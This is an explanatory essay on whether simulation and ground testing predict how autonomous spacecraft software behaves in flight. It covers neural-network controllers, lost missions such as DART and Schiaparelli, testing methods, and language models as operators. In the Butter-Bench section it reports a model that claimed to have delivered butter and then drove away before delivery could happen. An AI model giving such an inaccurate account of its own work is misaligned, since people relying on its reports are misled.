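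Both reported problems appeared in the processor tests. The network was issuing new directions before the satellite had settled from the previous turn, so the engineers made it issue them less often. The commanded directions were also being calculated incorrectly. Thousands of simpler runs had not revealed this mistake, either because it was not there yet or because nobody had noticed it. The hardware tests had an important gap, since the engineers did not inject faults into the sensors or wheels.

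In orbit, the network behaved much as it had on the ground. The satellite's attitude was typically within 5 degrees of the simulated one. The largest differences came just after big turns, while the satellite was still settling. Its rotation rates also largely matched the simulated ones. An error of 5 degrees is tolerable when the sensor may point up to 30 degrees from its target, but it would be far too large for a telescope.

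The engineers made the comparison runs after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. This was reasonable because nobody can know a satellite's exact state days or weeks ahead, and the engineers regard ground tests as a guide to trends and likely ranges. But such a match shows only that the simulators could reproduce the flight once the starting conditions were known. A stricter method is to publish a range for each result before the flight. If the engineers claim 95% confidence in their ranges, about 19 of every 20 results should fall inside them.

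Judging by the output of the watchdog that monitored the network, the flight also stayed within the conditions the engineers had simulated, so it tested the simulators where they should have been most accurate. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit, but one scenario is too little evidence for so broad a claim. Even the textbook model matched the flight closely, so the more realistic tests seem to have been more useful for finding mistakes than for improving the prediction.

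### A satellite with unreliable wheels

The neural network in *LeLaR* had a harder job because it commanded the reaction wheels directly. It flew on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite built by the universities of Würzburg and TU Berlin. During training, the developers varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% about each axis. They also measured its sensor noise in a vacuum chamber and used noise 20% higher in the simulations.

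The simulations had not included several faults in the wheels. After being switched on, a wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the three wheels did not necessarily start together. At low speeds, a wheel sometimes failed to respond for several seconds and then jumped. The measured speed could also suddenly be wrong by more than 150 revolutions per minute.

On 17 December 2025, the network turned the satellite seven times in orbit, and the developers later simulated the same turns. The last six were identical 120-degree turns. A turn counted as settled once the satellite had stayed within 1 degree of its target on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

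| Six identical turns | Simulation | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest time to settle | 36 and 38 seconds | 44 and 96 seconds |
| Average time to settle | 37 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Turns that settled | 6 | 6 |

Whether the simulator predicted the flight depends on which measure matters to the mission. It correctly predicted that every turn would settle, but the turns in orbit took nearly twice as long on average and varied much more. Every turn in orbit took more than 40 seconds, whereas none in the simulated set did. If operators had allowed 60 seconds for each turn before taking a photograph, the simulated satellite would always have been ready, but the real one would have been late for four of the six turns.

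The developers judged the network by its final accuracy, because the speed of a turn depends heavily on disturbances they had not modelled. They chose not to add the wheel faults to the simulator and retrain the network, because they wanted to see whether it would cope without that. It did, which is good evidence that the network is robust. But a robust controller can succeed even when the simulator has predicted its behaviour badly, so the result is not evidence that the simulator is accurate.

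The accuracy figures also come from the satellite's own gyroscopes, which measure how fast it turns. InnoCube has no star tracker (a camera that finds a spacecraft's direction from the stars). If the gyroscopes drifted, the satellite could have been pointing further from its target than the figures indicate.

### Seven minutes on the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres wide, that uses electric fans to move inside the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports a flight on 27 May 2025 in which a neural network replaced the robot's usual controller.

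The training began with easy moves and progressed through 22 levels, with increasing variety in the target's position and the robot's orientation and mass. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) report in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* that the network reached its target to within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees in about 92% of simulated cases. A network trained without the gradual levels succeeded in fewer than 10%. The team then tested the better network in NASA's own simulator and on a granite table, where the robot floats on air but can only move across the flat surface.

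The team had about seven minutes on the station and attempted eight manoeuvres. The robot undocked and stopped slightly short of its half-metre target, but within tolerance. It then turned and moved as commanded. The first docking attempt failed. When the robot's position error exceeded a limit, its software returned control to the usual controller, which held it still. A human operator started a second attempt, and the robot docked successfully while out of contact.

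Chapin and colleagues could not determine why the first attempt failed, but they suspect that the robot misjudged its position because the station was moving. If so, the problem arose outside the network, in a part of the system that the training simulator left out. The simulator contained only the robot, with no walls or dock, and the robot did not have to find its position by camera.

Seven of the eight attempts in flight succeeded. That is 88%, close to the simulated 92%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 47% and nearly 100%. The manoeuvres also differed from the random moves in the simulation, and somebody had to start the second docking attempt. The flight therefore gives only weak support for Stewart and colleagues' belief that their other simulated results, which there was no time to check on the station, would have held there too.

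*Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (2025) reports another Astrobee experiment, in which a neural network had a safer role. The network supplied only a first guess at the robot's path, which a conventional program then improved. This cut the number of calculation steps by 60% in cases that involved rotation and by 50% in cases with obstacles like those in the network's training. A poor guess would mainly slow the calculation, though it could also lead the program to a worse path or to none. Transfer from simulation therefore matters less than when a network controls the fans.

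### Ranking controllers and predicting failures

A simulator that gets failure rates wrong may still show which controller is better. To check this, researchers run several controllers in simulation and on a real robot, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. A rank correlation compares only how the two sets of scores order the controllers.

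A perfect correlation can hide a large error, as in this invented example:

| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 90% |
| B | 97% | 84% |
| C | 94% | 75% |
| D | 90% | 63% |

The correlation is exactly 1, so a team could safely use this simulator to choose controller A. But A fails ten times as often in reality as in simulation. The team could use the four results to correct the simulated score of a fifth controller if it resembles the others, but a controller that works differently may have different weaknesses.

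A high correlation between simulated and real success rates does not guarantee that the simulator ranks controllers correctly. Stewart and colleagues trained three networks, which succeeded in about 10%, 92% and 95% of simulated cases, and tested only the second on hardware. If the real rates were 5%, 90% and 80%, the correlation would be 0.99, even though the best network in simulation would not be the best in reality. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the very poor network, which no team would have considered flying. Researchers should therefore report how well the simulator ranks the controllers that a team might realistically choose.

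The flights so far provide little evidence about whether controllers rank the same in flight as in simulation. Astrobee's usual controller was more accurate than the network in simulation, and the network showed similar drift on the granite table, so that ranking seems to have held in the laboratory. Chapin and colleagues compared the network's flight on the station with a simulated run of the usual controller, which does not test the ranking independently.

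InnoCube's usual controller settled within 1 degree in only three of seven turns, while the network did so in all seven. However, its designers needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees, and *LeLaR* gives no simulated results for the usual controller. The network's times on six varied turns show that simulation can be unreliable even for ranking turns by speed. The slowest turn in simulation took 96 seconds, but in orbit it took 78 and was the third fastest. The rank correlation between the two sets of times is about 0.37, which is too low to distinguish from chance with six turns.

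Choosing the best of many controllers adds another error, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose a team tests 20 controllers in 59 simulated missions each, and every controller has a true failure rate of 5%. The chance that at least one has no failures is about 63%. If the team reports only that controller's record, it will appear to have shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Vincent and colleagues show that the statistics must account for the number of controllers compared. With a simple correction for 20 controllers, the winner needs 117 missions without a failure instead of 59. This corrects only for luck, and trying more controllers also makes it more likely that one wins by exploiting a mistake in the simulator.

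## Whether tests can prepare for conditions nobody foresaw

A simulator can rank controllers correctly and predict their ordinary failures well, yet omit a condition the spacecraft will encounter. Investigators have traced several lost missions to such omissions. With their reports, we can ask whether an affordable test would have exposed each problem before launch.

### DART and the unused velocity reading

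In April 2005 NASA launched DART, a spacecraft meant to approach an old communications satellite and manoeuvre around it for most of a day without help. (NASA later gave the same name to a spacecraft that hit an asteroid.) It could not receive commands, because its designers wanted to demonstrate autonomy. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains how DART ran into the satellite less than 11 hours into the mission.

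DART's software kept an estimate of its position and speed and compared it with measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's readings. But the receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so each new estimate also drifted away from the measurements, and the software reset itself about every three minutes. The thrusters kept firing in response to the bad data and used far too much fuel. Ground staff could see this but could not intervene.

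DART also had to fly through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, before its close-range sensor would start measuring distance. It missed the sphere by less than two metres. The collision-avoidance software reacted 83 seconds before DART hit the satellite, but it relied on the same faulty data. The two spacecraft collided at 1.5 metres per second, when DART's software had calculated that they were 130 metres apart and separating. Both survived, but DART met none of its 14 objectives for close-range flight.

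The team had never installed the fix for this known bug, and the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. Most of the team thought the software did not use the velocity reading, so the receiver's testers saw no reason to correct the error or reproduce it in the simulator. Shortly before launch, engineers also changed the gain, which sets how much measurements correct the estimate, and skipped the proper tests to keep to the launch date. The investigators later found that the original gain would have ended the cycle of resets, and that adequate testing would have revealed the problem with the new one.

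The software was required to tolerate velocity errors of up to 2 metres per second, over three times the actual error. Testing it at that limit would have shown that it could not meet the requirement, even if no one had imagined a faulty receiver.

### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent a test lander, Schiaparelli, to Mars in 2016, and it crashed. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of the inquiry, which Tolker-Nielsen chaired as ESA's inspector general.

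When the parachute opened, the capsule swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a flag showing that it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the software calculated orientation as if the capsule were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. This made the estimated orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the capsule were almost upside down.

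The radar then worked correctly. To get the altitude, the software multiplied the radar's distance to the ground by the cosine of the capsule's angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres would give an altitude of about 3.6 kilometres below ground. A consistency check detected that the radar and the other sensors disagreed. The designers had assumed that a radar error would cause any such disagreement, but also that the capsule could not land without radar. After five seconds, the software used the radar anyway, still with the wrong orientation for the capsule. It released the parachute and fired the braking thrusters for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30 (ESA, *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*). The capsule fell 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

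Engineers had simulated Schiaparelli's descent many times with random variations, and had no other way to check the whole landing beforehand. Their parachute model left out the rapid changes in canopy area that follow a supersonic opening, which NASA knew about from wind tunnels and earlier missions. When NASA engineers ran their own model of Schiaparelli after the crash, the swinging exceeded the sensor's limit in many runs.

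The team had also never tested the sensor at its limit after receiving it. Its engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, which would have caused an error of only 3 degrees even at 200 degrees per second. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded with an error that small. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* reports that computer simulations clearly reproduced the failure once they included the erroneous sensor data. A feasible test would therefore have caught the failure if someone had first measured how long the flag lasted.

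### Two lunar landers

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater on its way down, the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude jumped. The software classified the jump as an altimeter fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. ispace (2023) explains that engineers had added this filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed. The lander finished its planned descent about 5 kilometres too high, sinking at less than 1 metre per second. At that speed it would have needed at least 83 minutes to reach the surface, but it ran out of fuel and fell.

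The original landing site was a plain with few craters, SpaceNews reported. Moon Monday, a publication on lunar exploration, reported that ispace settled on the final site only about a month before launch, according to its technology chief, Ryo Ujiie. The company had tested extensively for the earlier site. Its simulations used real terrain data, so a few simulated descents along the new route, including the rim, would probably have revealed the problem.

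ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025 for nearly the opposite reason. This time the altimeter, a laser rangefinder, did not work properly. According to Moon Monday, it gave correct readings only from about a kilometre up, which left too little time to brake. It was a different model from the first lander's, because the supplier had stopped making that one. ispace (2025) found no fault in the landing software. The company thinks that the rangefinder either deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as expected. Realistic ground tests could have revealed poor performance from the start, but deterioration in flight is much harder to reproduce. The company expects new sensors and wider testing to add up to 1.5 billion yen to the cost of its next two missions, or about $10 million according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2*.

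Giving the altimeter's readings more weight in the software would have saved the first lander but not the second. A team that tests only for the fault behind its last accident can easily miss a different fault that could cause another.

### Ingenuity's last flight

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity crashed on its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024. It navigated by following features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. According to NASA, engineers had designed this system for flat, pebbly ground, and it was more than sufficient for the first five flights. But by the last flight, the helicopter was among steep sand ripples with few features to follow.

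NASA JPL's *Ingenuity's Hard Landing* gives the most likely sequence of events. The navigation system could not track enough features, so the helicopter was moving sideways too fast when it touched down. It hit a sloping ripple and tipped, which overloaded the spinning blades. All four broke about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade came off, and the extra demand for power cut off communication. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, acknowledged that other explanations remain possible.

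Ingenuity had flown over similar ground four weeks earlier. NASA JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) describes that ground as the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand the helicopter had crossed, and NASA JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA’s Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024) notes that the navigation system had difficulty tracking it. Engineers could have simulated such ground, but the results might not have saved the helicopter. It was already among the ripples, so its operators could only have left it on the ground or risked another flight.

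### Known conditions and real surprises

Most of these accidents involved conditions that people could have foreseen. DART's team knew about a bug, NASA's parachute engineers knew how violently a capsule could swing, the crater rim was in the terrain data, and Ingenuity's operators had seen the sand. The possible exception is the rangefinder, whose fault may have developed on the way to the Moon. Better testing under known conditions could therefore prevent many failures, though it would not solve the problem of unforeseen conditions.

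Hindsight makes the failure look easier to foresee than it was. An investigator works back from the crash to a single cause, while a team preparing for launch has a long list of possible failures and too little time to test for them all. Schiaparelli's engineers could have found reports on supersonic parachutes, but they would also have found reports on many other effects that turned out not to matter.

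Unforeseen conditions do occur, and some are harmless. Before Schiaparelli's parachute opened, the lander's spin rose unexpectedly from 16 to 18 degrees per second and then fell to 12. Investigators suspected that pieces of thermal blanket had burned away unevenly, as had apparently happened on an earlier NASA mission, but they did not investigate fully because the spin had not contributed to the crash. Accident reports contain few harmless surprises, so they are a poor guide to how often spacecraft survive unforeseen conditions.

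### The untested remainder

Even a small share of missions outside the tested conditions can account for most failures. Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of missions under conditions that testers covered. Another 2% of missions meet a condition outside the tests, and half of those fail. The total failure rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 1.1%

The overall failure rate of about 1.1% is 11 times the rate in the tests, and about 91% of the failures come from the 2% of cases in untested conditions. Making the system more reliable in tested conditions would therefore barely change the overall rate, but halving the failure rate in untested conditions, from 50% to 25%, would reduce it to about 0.6%.

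Tests cannot show how likely a mission is to meet conditions they do not cover, but a record of earlier missions can give a rough estimate. The method divides the number of kinds of condition seen exactly once by the total number of observations. It goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. For example, suppose a rover has made 200 drives, each on one main kind of ground, and has met four kinds only once. The chance that its next drive will be on a kind it has never met is about 4 ÷ 200, or 2%.

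The estimate assumes that the next drive will cross the same mix of terrain as earlier ones, so it is least reliable when a robot enters a new region, as Ingenuity did. It also depends on how finely people divide the terrain into types.

The other figure, the 50%, is harder to estimate because testers would have to watch the system in conditions they had not thought of. Several methods are meant to approximate this.

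### Outside testers and secret scenarios

Developers usually inject the faults they already worry about. An independent team worries about different faults and has no reason to avoid the weak parts of the design. NASA had engineers overseeing the contractor on DART, but the project's managers ruled that independent tests of some flight components were outside the engineers' job. The project analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working altogether, but not what would happen if it kept working with slightly wrong output. An outside team that injected velocity errors of 0.5, 1 and 2 metres per second might have found the problem quickly.

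Two teams working separately can also estimate how many hazards they both missed. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and the other lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 different hazards, so about four are missing. But the teams probably have similar training and find the same hazards obvious, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate is therefore better treated as a minimum.

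Testers can also withhold scenarios from the developers until the system is finished. If a system succeeds in 98% of the scenarios its developers practised on but only 40 of 50 withheld ones, the difference suggests that much of the first score came from preparation for particular cases. Even with 50 withheld scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on such scenarios is wide, from about 66% to 90%.

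A secret scenario loses most of its value after one use. If the system fails when its antenna is blocked, for example, the developers will fix that problem, and passing the same scenario again will show only that the fix works. A long programme therefore keeps needing new scenarios, which become harder to devise as the testers use up their best ideas. The scenarios also come from people, so a good score applies to the kinds of surprise that those people tend to invent.

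### Combinations of conditions

Many failures happen only when several conditions occur together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten settings with three possible values each have 59,049 combinations. In combinatorial testing, engineers choose a small set of tests that includes every pair of values from different settings at least once. The ten settings have 405 such pairs, and fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover them all.

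DART shows both the appeal and the limits of this method. Its cycle of resets needed a navigation error large enough to trigger the first reset, a wrong velocity reading and the lowered gain. With two values for each, four of the eight combinations are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | Initial navigation error | GPS velocity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | Accurate | Original |
| 2 | Small | Wrong | Lowered |
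| 3 | Large | Accurate | Lowered |
| 4 | Large | Wrong | Original |

None of the four tests combines a large error, a wrong velocity and the lowered gain, so DART would have passed them all. Another set of four tests also covers every pair but includes the combination that caused the failure, so the result would have depended on which set the engineers chose. Remote Agent's automatically generated tests had the same gap. Covering every group of three values for ten settings takes several dozen tests, which is still practical in most simulators.

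Testers using this method still have to decide which settings belong on the list. DART's engineers thought the software did not use the velocity reading, so they would probably have left that reading off.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

In adaptive stress testing, a program searches a simulator for the most probable sequence of events that makes the system fail. Hobbs and colleagues mention it as an emerging way to find unusual cases while simulations still take little compute. Importance sampling, by contrast, estimates how often a failure occurs once testers know how to cause it.

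Take an invented lander that makes ten radar readings during its final descent. Each reading has a 98.9% chance of being good, a 1% chance of being missing and a 0.1% chance of being badly wrong. A missing reading adds 1 metre to the error in the lander's estimated altitude, a wrong one adds 4 metres, and a good one removes the error. The lander crashes if the error reaches 5 metres. The search program doesn't know these rules. It can only choose the readings and see what happens. It gives a higher score to runs with larger errors and, once it has found a crash, to crashes with more probable causes. A search might go like this:

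1. In the first runs every reading is good, the error stays at zero and the score is low.
2. In a later run one reading is missing and the error reaches 1 metre. The program tries more runs like this one and adds further missing readings next to the first.
3. With five missing readings in a row, the lander crashes. The probability of that exact sequence is 0.01⁵ × 0.989⁵, or about one in 11 billion, so a tester could reasonably ignore it.
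4. The program looks for a likelier crash by swapping some of the missing readings for wrong or good ones. It finds that one wrong reading followed by one missing reading is enough. The probability is now 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.989⁸, or about one in 110,000.
5. It removes each of the two bad readings in turn. The lander survives both times, so the program keeps the pair as the likeliest failure it has found.

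The pair can start at any of nine places in the descent, and its order doesn't matter, so the chance that a descent includes it, with nothing else wrong, is about one in 6,000. Testers who picked readings at random would need about 6,000 descents, on average, to see one such crash. A search that learns from near misses can often find one much sooner, and it gives the engineers a specific sequence to fix. However, it does not rule out a likelier failure.

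A search program can use only the events that the simulator offers. If ispace had searched through altimeter faults over a simulated flat plain, the program could not have tested a flight over a crater rim. For Schiaparelli, a search could have made the capsule swing past its sensor's limit if the parachute model allowed it. But if the sensor's saturation flag lasted 15 milliseconds in the simulator, the simulated capsule would probably still have landed safely.

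Tolker-Nielsen recommended a simpler way to look beyond the usual random runs. Engineers would work out which quantities affect the result most, set them all to their worst expected values together and see whether the system survives. Schiaparelli's simulations before the flight had produced swings of more than 150 degrees per second, but no one had checked how much faster the capsule might swing if several conditions were unfavourable at once.

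### Scoring the response to a surprise

Testers can also measure how well a system responds to change in general. They let it work in familiar conditions, then change something without warning, such as how strongly its wheels grip. They record how soon it detects the change, how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and how much of its earlier performance it keeps. The last measure can be deceptive, as these two invented rovers show:

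| | Success on familiar drives | Success after a surprise | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover A | 95% | 57% | 60% |
| Rover B | 90% | 81% | 90% |

Rover B copes much better with surprises, but if only 2% of drives contain one, rover A succeeds in about 94% of all drives and rover B in about 90%. Rover B succeeds more often overall only when surprises affect more than about 17% of drives. Below that rate, an agency might still prefer rover B if a failure after a surprise is more likely to destroy the rover than an ordinary failure. The test report therefore needs to separate drives that the rover abandoned safely from those in which it was lost.

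Flights have produced little evidence about real changes of this kind. InnoCube's neural network coped with wheel faults missing from its training, but its task was fairly forgiving because a late turn could still succeed. The watchdog that Hobbs and colleagues flew encountered only familiar conditions, so the flight did not show whether it would recognise unfamiliar ones.

### Do invented surprises predict real ones?

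Some engineers think a few general skills protect a system against most surprises, and that testers can measure these skills with any reasonable selection of stand-ins for the unforeseen conditions. The system should notice when its readings don't fit together, keep spare fuel, power and time, and retreat to a safe state while it still can. Spare resources are the best example because their value doesn't depend on the cause of the trouble. A rover that usually ends the day with half its battery charge can survive a long delay, whether from sand, cold or a software fault no one has thought of.

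Sceptics reply that the right response to a surprise depends heavily on its cause. DART, Schiaparelli and ispace's first lander all had software that detected a serious disagreement in its data and then did what its designers had intended. ispace's filter is the hardest case for supporters of testing with invented surprises. If testers had injected a broken altimeter, the software would have correctly ignored it and passed. In flight, the software ignored an altimeter that was right, and this destroyed the lander. A good score on the invented surprise would therefore have supported the wrong conclusion.

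A better test would produce the same symptom from different causes. In some runs the altimeter would be broken, and in others the ground would really fall away, so the software could pass only by finding out which had happened. It might compare the altimeter with a map, or keep checking the readings for a while instead of rejecting them permanently. The testers would still need to think of both causes, however.

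A system that learns from tests may also learn the habits of the people who wrote the tests. If every fault in the simulator starts suddenly, a network may learn to detect sudden jumps and miss a sensor that drifts slowly over a month. It would still do well on those tests, and so appear good at handling surprises in general.

Testing several systems on three sets of surprises could help settle the dispute. One team would write the first set, another team that had never met the first would write the second, and the third would consist of reconstructed problems from real missions. If the systems that did best on the invented surprises also did best on the real ones, that would support testing with invented surprises. If scores fell sharply with each new set, or the ranking of the systems changed, the results would favour the sceptics. The experiment would need more than six systems, because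 with so few, even a rank correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

The choice of real problems would matter too. Developers have read about the famous accidents and may have designed their systems to avoid them, so the testers would need unpublished cases from the agencies' own records. They should also include surprises that did no harm, such as Schiaparelli's unexpected spin. A collection of accidents alone would include only surprises that earlier spacecraft had failed to handle, so it would make every system look worse than it is.

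## Whether language models can be tested like earlier mission software

Testers who rebuild old accidents as secret scenarios have a further problem if the system is a large language model, because it probably learned from reports on DART and Schiaparelli. A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It can also choose from a list of commands when given a description of a spacecraft's state. Nobody has to program it for the particular mission, which makes it attractive as an operator but hard to test.

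The best-known language models in space work have had limited roles. *ASTREA* (2025) describes Space Llama, a model on the International Space Station that helps astronauts find documents and maintain equipment. It was not meant to run a mission. The model that planned two of Perseverance's drives in December 2025 finished its work before the rover moved. Most of the evidence about language models as operators therefore comes from simulators, a video game and an office robot.

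### What the older methods assumed

CASPER's developers could test it with ordinary, extreme and random values because its inputs were quantities with known ranges. A language model's inputs are instructions, logs and sometimes photographs, so testers can't define an extreme value for a sentence or list the settings they would need to pair for combinatorial testing.

The testers of Perseverance's planner also had 154 written requirements to test it against. A mission team can write requirements for a language model's job, but the model's makers trained it for general use, so no part of it corresponds to a particular requirement. If it fails a test, engineers have no faulty line of code to repair. They can add an outside check, reword its instructions or retrain it, but rewording or retraining may change its behaviour in situations it used to handle well.

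The same model can also give different answers to the same question. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely one. *SpaceMind* (2026), which tests a model that inspects and approaches satellites, keeps the temperature at 0.3 or below to make the output more consistent. Consistent answers may still be wrong.

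Testers need to repeat each scenario as well as vary it, so that they can tell consistent failures from random ones. Suppose one model always fails in one scenario out of ten and succeeds in the rest, while another has a 10% chance of failing in any scenario. A test that runs each scenario once would give both a score of about 90%. If the spacecraft can recognise a bad plan and request another, the second model's failure rate falls to 1%, while the first model's stays at 10%. *SpaceMind*'s main comparison has 135 runs across 45 combinations of satellite, task and starting position. The three runs for each combination are split among different ways of prompting the model, so there are too few to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

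An average score can hide a poor run. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the company Andon Labs, ranks models by how much money they have after running a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The score, which the research group Epoch AI also publishes, is an average over five runs. Poor runs matter more in spaceflight than in business, because a spacecraft may not survive even one.

### Five identical runs around Enceladus

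Maranto (2024), in *LLMSat*, put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated spacecraft orbiting Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn. This was an undergraduate thesis at the University of Toronto, and it used Kerbal Space Program, a video game with fairly realistic orbits, modified to resemble the real solar system. The model typed commands into a text console. At each step it wrote down its reasoning, issued one command and read the result. Maranto ran each of three missions five times from the same starting conditions:

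| Mission | Successes | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take a temperature reading below 100 km | 4 of 5 | The model took the reading at 147 km |
| Take one reading above 100 km, and another below 80 km in a steeply tilted orbit | 2 of 5 | One reading was too high, one spacecraft escaped from Enceladus, and one run mixed up the two readings |
| Recognise that the spacecraft can't land and bring back a sample | 3 of 5 | One run burned fuel first, and another planned a manoeuvre and went to sleep |

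(Maranto's table gives the second success rate as 45%, which is impossible with five runs.)

In the failed run of the first mission, the model lowered one side of its orbit to 95 kilometres but took the reading while still on the high side. The console displayed the altitude beside the temperature. The model noted that it was above the lowest point of its orbit but reported the reading anyway. A conventional program that compared the altitude with the limit would not have made this mistake, and the model avoided it in the other four runs.

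Maranto concluded that the model performed poorly as missions became more complex. The measure of complexity was the average amount of text the model read and wrote in each mission. The results fit that conclusion, but five runs per mission are too few to establish it. Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to 99%, and two in five with a rate from 5% to 85%. The amount of text also varied more than fivefold between runs of the second mission, so it partly measures how much difficulty the model had.

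GPT-4 and its success rates are long out of date, but the experiment's design is still useful, particularly the repeated runs and the mission the model was supposed to turn down.

### The same pilot with different instructions

Researchers in Madrid and at MIT used the same game for a harder test of steering. In Rodriguez-Fernandez, Carrasco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Spacecraft Operators*, GPT-3.5 received positions and speeds as text and fired the thrusters of a spacecraft chasing another that tried to escape. Their entry came second in a public competition. A follow-up, Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares (2025), in *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program*, added a human pilot and a smaller model, Llama 3, which the researchers trained on recorded flights. In the scenario where the target fires its engine at full power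 once the pursuer gets close, the results were:

| Controller | Average closest approach |
|---|---|
| Network trained by trial and error | 2,346 m |
| GPT-3.5, plain instructions | 328 m |
| Simple baseline program | 225 m |
| Two conventional controllers | 61 m and 48 m |
| Llama 3, trained on 25 flights | 29 m |
| GPT-3.5, improved instructions | 22 m |
| Human pilot | 6 m |

GPT-3.5 did worse than the simple baseline program when given plain instructions, but it beat both conventional controllers when the instructions told it to reason step by step and included one worked example. The share of runs that failed outright, mostly because the model issued a command in the wrong format, fell from 37.5% to zero across four scenarios.

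The new wording was only part of the reason the failures stopped. The researchers also used the newest version of GPT-3.5, and their own code calculated the direction of motion because the model was bad at arithmetic with large numbers. The zero failure rate is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the number of runs may have been small. The earlier failure rate of 37.5% could be three runs in eight, and eight runs without a failure would support a claim of only about 69% reliability.

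Wording can also make a model perform worse. One set of instructions included a hint to accelerate towards the target. Carrasco and colleagues later blamed that hint for making the spacecraft overshoot, because the model kept accelerating. With another version of the instructions, the model tended to copy the first worked example. A test of a language model is therefore also a test of its instructions, and changing one sentence may require new tests.

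The time a model takes to answer also affects how well it flies. The trained Llama 3 needed about 3.3 seconds per command. In one example from the chase, the two spacecraft were closing at about 28 metres per second, so they would have moved some 90 metres closer before the command arrived. A test that pauses the simulation while the model generates its command would not measure the effect of this delay.

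### People and models with the same robot

Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in practical jobs, also compared language models with people on a real robot. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. Its own software handled the driving, and the language model chose actions such as moving to a point on the map, taking a photograph or sending a message. Three people operated the same robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout of the building beforehand. This is close to the comparison that Zillich proposed in 2012, with success as the only score. Each of six models tried each task five times:

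| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

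The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its 30 attempts, while the human participants averaged 95%. The models did worst on ordinary abilities that a flight examiner would not think to test. One model reported that it had delivered the butter, then drove the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter.

Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% for route planning to luck, because the robot drifted round a corner during failed attempts and ended up within reach of the kitchen. In one attempt at finding the butter, the model had probably picked the right bag, but it got lost trying to get a closer look and gave up. That counted as a failure, although on a mission giving no answer may be better than making a confident guess.

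The robot also drove down stairs. Telling the model that it had wheels made it avoid them, but it still sometimes drove over the edge while moving closer to photograph them. Andon Labs' post *LLM robots can't pass butter* says the robot could solve mathematics problems that no one at the company could.

### Planning tests from 2026

More recent models do much better at planning. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on 35 problems of seven kinds, such as scheduling antennas, photographing regions from orbit and designing groups of satellites. Each system was a language model with software that let it read files and run code. It had two hours per problem to write its own planning program, and a separate checker tested the resulting plan for timing, geometry and use of resources.

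Two systems, built on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, produced valid plans for all 35 problems. The weakest system produced valid plans for 23. The best system's average score beat the reference solutions, most of which came from specialised programs, in four of the seven kinds of problem. Under the formula for trials without failures, 35 successes support a claim of about 92% reliability on problems like these, a much higher figure than any of the earlier experiments could support.

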